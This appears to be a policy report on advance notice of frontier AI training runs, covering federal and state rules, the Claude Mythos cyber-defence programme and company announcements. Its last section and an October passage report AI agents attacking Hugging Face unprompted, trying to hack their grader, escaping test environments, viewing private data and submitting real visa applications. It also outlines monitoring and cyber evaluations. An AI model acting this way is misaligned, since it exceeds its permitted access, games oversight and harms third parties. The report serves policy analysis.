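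The new approach has the advantage that cyber agencies would learn what a model can do to a computer network, and could skip the many large models that are poor at hacking. But it gives officials less warning. They would learn much more about a model than under the Commerce rule, but only a month or so before release, whereas the Commerce rule would often have given them a rough idea of what was coming many months ahead. A government could use both, starting with a compute notice and asking for access when the model was ready to test.

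The order declines to authorise mandatory licences, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies would probably consider this when deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme.

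Customers may add to the pressure to take part. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of a compliance firm, predicted that participation could become "an unofficial requirement". Companies that sell to government agencies would find it especially hard to refuse. This pressure might bring most leading developers into the scheme, but it would not apply to a model that a developer kept secret for its own research, because that model would have no customers.

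### A framework the public could not read

Officials had until 1 August 2026 to create the tests and design the scheme. They could build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which already reviewed some models under voluntary agreements. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI as taking part by May. Those agreements cover access to models and don't require public disclosure, so the public can learn little from them about how early the companies talk to officials.

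By late July the framework was reportedly near completion, but the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model remained uncertain, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still not published it in September.

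Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn what worries the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the general terms, such as when companies should contact the government and which agencies hear about a covered model, because publishing them would reveal little. Without those terms, a hospital can't know whether to expect a warning, and outsiders can't tell whether the scheme includes any notice before training.

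The Congressional Research Service also raised practical doubts. The order relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse meant to coordinate software repairs. The government might therefore lack the money to act on what developers disclosed. A voluntary scheme could also leave gaps if major developers declined to join or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

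### The October demand for incident reports

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications on the department's website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one.

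The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had created four days earlier to coordinate AI policy, responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios.

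Later events suggest that the Force announced the obligation before it had built the reporting system. A few days afterwards, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the head of the Force, was still presenting mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

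A leading developer would be unwise to ignore the demand, because it depends heavily on the government's goodwill. But the demand is hard to call a legal duty when companies don't know the deadline, the procedure or the penalty. Officials would learn from some incident reports about training they didn't know was under way. For example, if a model broke out of its training environment, the developer would have to disclose that it was training the model. Such reports would be a poor substitute for advance notice, since officials would hear only about the runs that went wrong.

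As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require a company to tell anyone about a training run before it begins.

### Proposals in Congress and from outside it

Several members of Congress want more disclosure, though most of their proposals concern risks that a company has already found. A House bill introduced on 25 June would make developers report dangerous capabilities of frontier models (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September, senators prepared a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

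Another House bill would require companies to publish details of a model's training data and the computing power behind it. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, the bill's sponsors want documentation before commercial deployment. Both items are on Belfield's list, but a company could wait to supply them until the model was ready to sell. The sponsors mainly want to help customers judge a model's biases and limits, which doesn't require earlier notice.

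Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand instead proposed using the Defense Department's power as a customer. Their bill, S. 5601, would apply to suppliers with at least $100 million in AI contracts that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that used a model from a company that had. These suppliers would report their security measures with each bid and confirm them at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report any "information, incident or development" that posed an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A strong forecast that a coming model would be able to attack military networks might count as such information, but a company's lawyers could just as easily conclude that a forecast isn't yet a risk.

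In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the administration to examine upcoming frontier models for cyber and weapons abilities, and to withhold government contracts from companies that failed the review. CNA reported that the requirements would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Officials would therefore know which companies were covered before a new training run started, without waiting for a FLOP estimate. But the group asked for a review before release, which wouldn't by itself give officials a start date for training.

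In October the group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Belfield's list doesn't include this information, which could matter a great deal to anyone interpreting a training notice. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI raised that rate to sixfold, the example run done a year later would be equivalent to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency, instead of 9.3 × 10^26. An official who relied on the old rate would underestimate that figure by half. Disclosure of AI's role would help officials notice such a change, but they would still need notice of each run to know when to expect the resulting model.

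### What the states learn before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has "initiated" such training, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, but the law does not require it to tell the state that the run has started.

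A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The state and the public can learn the company's general policy from this framework, but little about its next model. Before deploying a new model, the company must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments. It can do so on the day of release, so the report may provide no advance notice.

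California's best source of early information is a summary of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Large developers must send one to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. If the company in the example started using its new model internally when pretraining ended, 60 days of internal use would precede release, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that a quarterly summary fell within that period. The office is a sensible recipient if the company has found a serious danger. But the summary describes risks from a model that already exists, and a company that found few risks might write very little about it.

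California's law also covers models that a company never releases. The EU's rules may miss these models if the company uses them only for research outside Europe, but California would at least receive information about the risks of using them internally. California could therefore learn more about these models than the EU, although usually later.

Companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting an incident during training could therefore reveal an unreleased model to the state, as it could under the federal demand. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.25% of the example run's cost, so the law probably depends more on publicity and employees who report violations than on fines.

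California chose this approach because lawmakers knew too little about AI's risks to write detailed rules but thought it dangerous to wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The law requires risk assessments and incident reports instead of training dates because lawmakers wanted to learn from what happens, while advance notice is more useful to people who need to prepare. Advance notice could still help lawmakers learn, since a forecast filed before training would give the state something to compare with the result.

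Ziosi reports that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026. Registration identifies the companies the state can question, but not their training runs. If both states follow California's approach to disclosure, they will learn about a company's safety policies well before a model's release, about some risks from internal use shortly before release, and about the model itself at roughly the same time as the public.

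The state laws may also face a challenge from Congress. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The ban would almost certainly cover a requirement to announce a training run, so only the federal government could impose one during that time.

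## Claude Mythos Preview and the time defenders had

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. This is probably the best-documented case of defenders getting a head start on a frontier model. However, the head start came from access to a finished model, so the case is only indirect evidence of the value of a training notice.

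### Who knew, and when

The earliest information comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. During training, early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it spent 24 hours checking an early version before most staff could use it, which it had never done before. Staff got the early version on 24 February. That month Anthropic also began using an early copy to look for flaws in open-source software, according to its public dashboard of reported flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

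The public learned about the model by accident, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured online data store. Fortune reported its contents on 26 March. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the company had written that training was complete and that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start through early access. It then confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

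It is harder to establish when governments heard. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials but doesn't date them. The system card says the outside testers included government organisations, and Germany's cyber agency had been in contact with Anthropic for a few weeks before the announcement. Some governments therefore knew in advance, but outsiders can't tell whether they heard in February or in late March.

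| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use it to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic begins scanning open-source code | Anthropic, and the maintainers it contacted |
| March | Many partners start using the model, "several weeks" before the announcement | Those partners |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak | Anyone, but without details of any flaw |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
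| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners | The public, without the strongest cyber abilities |
| 6 October | Anthropic widens its scheme for security professionals | Professionals who pass its checks |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, and lifted the relevant ones for Mythos 5.

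How long the partners' advantage lasted depends on which ability matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that partners received. On this evidence, partners might have expected rivals to catch up around November.

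The lead was shorter in finding flaws, if there was one at all. By early June, some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers can download these models, so restricting Mythos Preview could not keep this ability from criminals for long.

### Why finding flaws matters

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses it. Until recently, few people could do this in well-tested software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

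*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. For example, one minor flaw might let an attacker run a little code on a machine, and a second might give that code full control.

After a software maker publishes a patch for a flaw, users remain exposed until they install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes already-published flaws as in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones for this reason. Axios reports that Mythos Preview produced 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The model also built Windows exploits for roughly $2,000 each, by Anthropic's estimate.

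A hospital might need to test a patch before taking a system offline to install it. If attackers can write an exploit within hours, a sudden wave of patches could make the hospital less safe for a while. A useful head start therefore has to be long enough for users to install the patches.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed results from outside Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

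These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, starting with exploring the network, and AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

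With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because no defenders were watching it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the machinery.

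In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one that partners received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's April results understated what the model partners were already using could do.

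### What software makers did with the time

Mozilla's team had been using AI to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser since February. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla statement that the team fixed 22 flaws after using Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 in a single April release after using an early version of Mythos Preview. This is good evidence, because Mozilla is reporting repairs to its own product. But the two figures don't measure the difference between the models, since the team may also have searched harder the second time. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, according to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws.

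In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws across the whole programme. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Public records partly support these claims. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. In April the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws only because they could afford to search more. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

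Open-source projects received many more reports than they could handle. These projects often depend on volunteers, and much of the internet relies on their code. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted, and the November figures come from the latest version (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover flaws that any Claude model found, including Mythos Preview.

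| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic attributed the low share partly to the 90 days maintainers normally have before a flaw becomes public. It expected many more patches soon. By November, maintainers had had more than five months to deal with the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 of them, or 61 per cent, would still have had no known patch.

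Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and produced about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of the reports may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released quietly. The backlog was still real, since several maintainers had asked the company in May to slow down.

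In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records when the project was almost five months old. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. He found that Anthropic claimed 421 patches in one place and listed only 202 in another. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In 18 cases, someone had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested tool for transferring data, received five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

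In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier complained that hardly any of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it has published a coded fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. But the fingerprints can't show whether a flaw is serious, and Garrity's comparison suggests that readers should treat the headline number of serious flaws with caution.

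### Banks, cyber agencies and other governments

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic reports that the model helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This would be a real benefit, but it has little to do with repairing software before attackers catch up. Anthropic's April and May accounts don't mention financial regulators. A regulator without access to the model could still have asked banks how quickly they installed patches and pressed the slow ones to improve.

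AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control who can access their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This advice is sensible for any organisation and doesn't require access to the model.

An agency outside the programme had less to offer. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* relayed Anthropic's published figures to readers in Thailand. Those readers could learn that many flaws existed and install the patches already available, but they could not learn which other systems needed attention first. Most European agencies were probably in the same position, since only Germany's had reported being in talks with Anthropic.

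Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Most countries probably still had no participant. The US government responded with the voluntary testing scheme in its June order.

### What a notice before training would have added

Suppose Anthropic had begun pretraining on 1 November 2025, about 90 days before it started scanning code, and had announced the run publicly that day. Everyone would have had 157 days' notice before the April announcement, instead of the 12 days the leak gave them.

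Anthropic could have disclosed the size of the run, and perhaps predicted that the model would be much better at programming. It attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so it could also have warned that hacking would improve, though it would have struggled to predict by how much. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over the five months from November to April, the first estimate implies an improvement of about 54 per cent and the second about 109 per cent, so an official who relied on the best public estimate in November would have expected far too little improvement.

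The most worrying details came later still, when Anthropic learned from testing, not from a forecast, that the model could build complete attacks. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the "exact form" of AI's risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so detailed laws might have missed the most important ones. By late 2025 people knew more, but probably still too little to announce that a particular model would break into browsers and operating systems.

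Defenders could have done some of their work without that much detail. AISI's advice about updates and access controls would have been just as good in November. In May, Anthropic gave similar advice and admitted that it was not new. Many organisations had presumably failed to follow it because they lacked money or staff, and advance notice would not have given them either. Notice might have helped an IT manager argue for a larger budget, particularly if it included a date.

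| Task | What mainly held it up | What a notice in November could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Access to a strong model and money to run it | Defenders could have started with older models |
| Checking that flaws are real | Too few skilled reviewers | Anthropic could have arranged for more of them |
| Writing patches | Too few maintainers with time | Donors could have paid for more help |
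| Installing patches | Staff, testing and downtime | Hospitals and banks could have planned for it |
| Official testing | Time to build harder tests | AISI could have begun a simulation with active defenders |

More time alone would not have cleared the open-source backlog. At the same pace of about three patches a day, starting 90 days earlier would have let maintainers fix roughly 290 more flaws. In November, 4,458 were still unpatched. Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 checked reports. The company says it has not reported many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to do so.

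Early notice could have helped most here, by giving people time to hire. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with the up to $100 million it offered in free use of the model. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million would pay for 20 engineers for a year, and the dashboard covers 680 projects. If the groups had received the money in November, some of those engineers could have started work before the first reports arrived. But Garrity suspects that Anthropic didn't foresee how much human checking the project would need. If so, an early notice might have led donors to spend even more on finding flaws.

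Mozilla's staff could not have used the model to search Firefox before it existed, so advance notice of training could not have replaced access. Once an early version was running in February, Anthropic could have let more companies use it, and those with their own engineers would probably have gained several useful weeks. Earlier access would mostly have meant more reports for volunteers who already had a backlog.

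### Who gained from restricted access

The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction from the start in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The results at Mozilla suggest that he was right about companies that control their own code and have engineers to repair it. Their repairs also help people who never had access to the model, because a small clinic in another country may use the same browser and operating system as a large American bank. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, criminals could have searched the same software for flaws at the same time. The system card gives this risk as the reason for starting with a small group.

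Epoch AI's evidence supports a narrower version of this argument. For some months, the restriction kept most attackers from using a model that was unusually good at writing exploits. It did less to keep them from finding flaws, since older and smaller models could already find many. The restriction may also have been less urgent than Anthropic implied. GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, and Epoch AI observes that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe.

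The choice of partners is harder to defend. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) describes the release as a departure from how companies had previously launched such models. Anthropic chose who could join, and most of the named partners were large American technology companies. They could search their own products for vulnerabilities for free, while a smaller competitor had to wait. Governments without access could benefit from patches to Windows or Firefox but couldn't use the model to search software written only for their own tax offices or hospitals.

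Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the model sound powerful. When Amodei said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company was using frightening scenarios as marketing or trying to lock in its dominance. AISI's tests and Mozilla's patches show that the ability was more than a sales pitch, but they don't show that Anthropic picked the right 50 organisations.

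In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. That body could choose recipients by how many people depend on their software, and include hospitals or public agencies that an AI company might overlook. To do this before a model is ready, it would need advance notice of the model.

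## What OpenAI and Anthropic announced about coming models

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes told the public about unfinished models when no law required it. Five announcements between May 2024 and November 2026 show roughly how much a company discloses when it can choose what to say and when.

### May 2024: a run without a name or a size

In a post on 28 May 2024 announcing a safety committee of its board, OpenAI (2024) said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", which it expected to take the company to "the next level of capabilities". It gave no further details, as BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) pointed out.

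The post seems to have been mainly a response to critics. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had recently resigned, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI had disbanded the team he helped lead, according to PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training*. The only preparation that clearly followed was an internal review of OpenAI's safeguards, which the new committee had 90 days to complete.

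The public had nine months' notice if OpenAI meant GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and more than fourteen months' notice if it meant GPT-5.

Even an official who guessed correctly would have struggled to use the time. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report that OpenAI had been training a successor to GPT-4 called Orion, which improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, hinted that OpenAI was using Orion to write training data for smaller models. An official waiting for one large, impressive model might therefore have paid too little attention to the smaller ones.

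### June 2025: a warning about biology

OpenAI was much more specific a year later. On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it said it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology. A model at this level could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, narrowed the forecast to "some of the successors" of o3, the company's reasoning model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025).

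On 17 July, 29 days after the warning, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for a user. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* confirms that it was the first model the company treated as High in biology.

The forecast appears to have been accurate, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had come true. Nikki Teran of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk". This caution was sensible, but it means the launch doesn't prove that the model could help a novice.

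Some preparation followed. OpenAI had announced a biodefence summit for July, and Teran reports in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that it brought together government researchers and non-profit organisations. The company also prepared its own safeguards, including monitoring for people who ask dangerous questions over weeks or months.

OpenAI wanted society to prepare too, by screening synthetic DNA orders more strictly and detecting new diseases earlier, but nobody could do much of that in 29 days. OpenAI's own plan for wider biological resilience, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), came out almost a year after the warning.

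OpenAI used the same approach for hacking. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though new models could reach its High level and would set up a council of experienced cyber defenders, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg. Two months later, in February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. That was a short interval, but the council at least gave OpenAI outsiders to consult.

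### August 2026: Astra and a run on hold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which already existed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news first. OpenAI said it wanted to be open with the public and with security specialists, and that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

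A hospital could install overdue updates in 27 days, but OpenAI had not given it a release date to plan around. The most concrete repair on record came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built a second test. It used 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the maintainers.

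Defenders also got less of a head start than they had with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at launch, and to add more defenders afterwards. These defenders would have a stronger tool than the public, but they would not have months to use it before launch.

On 18 August OpenAI published a fuller account of its training, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed the two-week pause in RL on models intended for release and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security summarised the news for security professionals the next day in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

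OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after that account and told the public four days later, on 1 September. It announced the 1 October restart three weeks after it happened. For people who want to prepare for a model, knowing when training resumes is more important than knowing when it stops.

The August account is more specific about monitoring than about dates. Software checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These time limits are more useful than a general promise to be careful because an outsider could ask an embedded evaluator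 whether the company meets them.

### November 2026: a run that had not begun

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the only one of the five announcements made before the model's pretraining began. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it could get longer.

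If the run begins in January, the public will have had 32 to 62 days' notice. If training and the later stages take 150 days, as in the earlier example, the model would be released in June at the latest, about six or seven months after the announcement. An evaluator could hire staff in that time but wouldn't know which staff to hire, because Anthropic has not forecast what the model will be able to do.

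Anthropic is using the time to make its own preparations. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller research projects continued.

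Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported this the next day. The statement was among more than 90 pages of risk factors, so an official looking for notice of a training run would have had to find it there.

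### How the announcements compare with Belfield's list

| Announcement | State of the model | Lead time | Preparation on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Training had begun | 9 months to release, if it was GPT-4.5 | Review inside OpenAI |
| 18 June 2025 | Not named | 29 days to release | Biodefence summit; new safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | Working, still in development | 27 days to first rollout | Stricter security; plans for outside testing |
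| 18 August 2026 | RL run on hold | 10 days to the restart | Better monitoring inside OpenAI |
| 30 November 2026 | Pretraining had not begun | 1 to 2 months to the start | Staff moved inside Anthropic |

Most of the preparation took place inside the company that made the announcement. The clearest exception is the summit, which OpenAI also organised.

The next table scores the announcements against Belfield's eight items. "Yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point. For security, an outline is enough for a "yes", because Belfield would keep the details from the public.

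| Item | May 2024 | June 2025 | 7 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Compute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pretraining data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expected capability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Monitoring | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cluster | No | No | No | No | No |
| Security | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
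| Evaluators | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Total out of 8** | **1** | **3** | **3.5** | **3** | **2.5** |

Neither company ever disclosed the compute, data or cluster for a coming model. These details are commercially sensitive, but an official could check them against each other or against electricity use. The companies were more willing to describe their safeguards, which reflect well on them and are harder for outsiders to check.

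The announcements made earliest in a model's development gave the least information about its abilities. In May 2024 OpenAI used only a vague phrase, and in November 2026 Anthropic gave no forecast. The most informative statement about capability, in August 2026, was based on tests of a working model. One possible reason is that companies find it hard to predict abilities before training, but they may also have had forecasts that they preferred to keep private.

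### Harm before release

These lead times matter less if a model can harm people while its developer is still testing it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

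*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) points out that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the system grading them. The economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's guess, prompted by a rival's accident, though he adds that Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own.

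Anthropic's prospectus describes some of the year's incidents. Four of the company's models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and viewed a person's private data. In another of the year's incidents, a model being trained or tested reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

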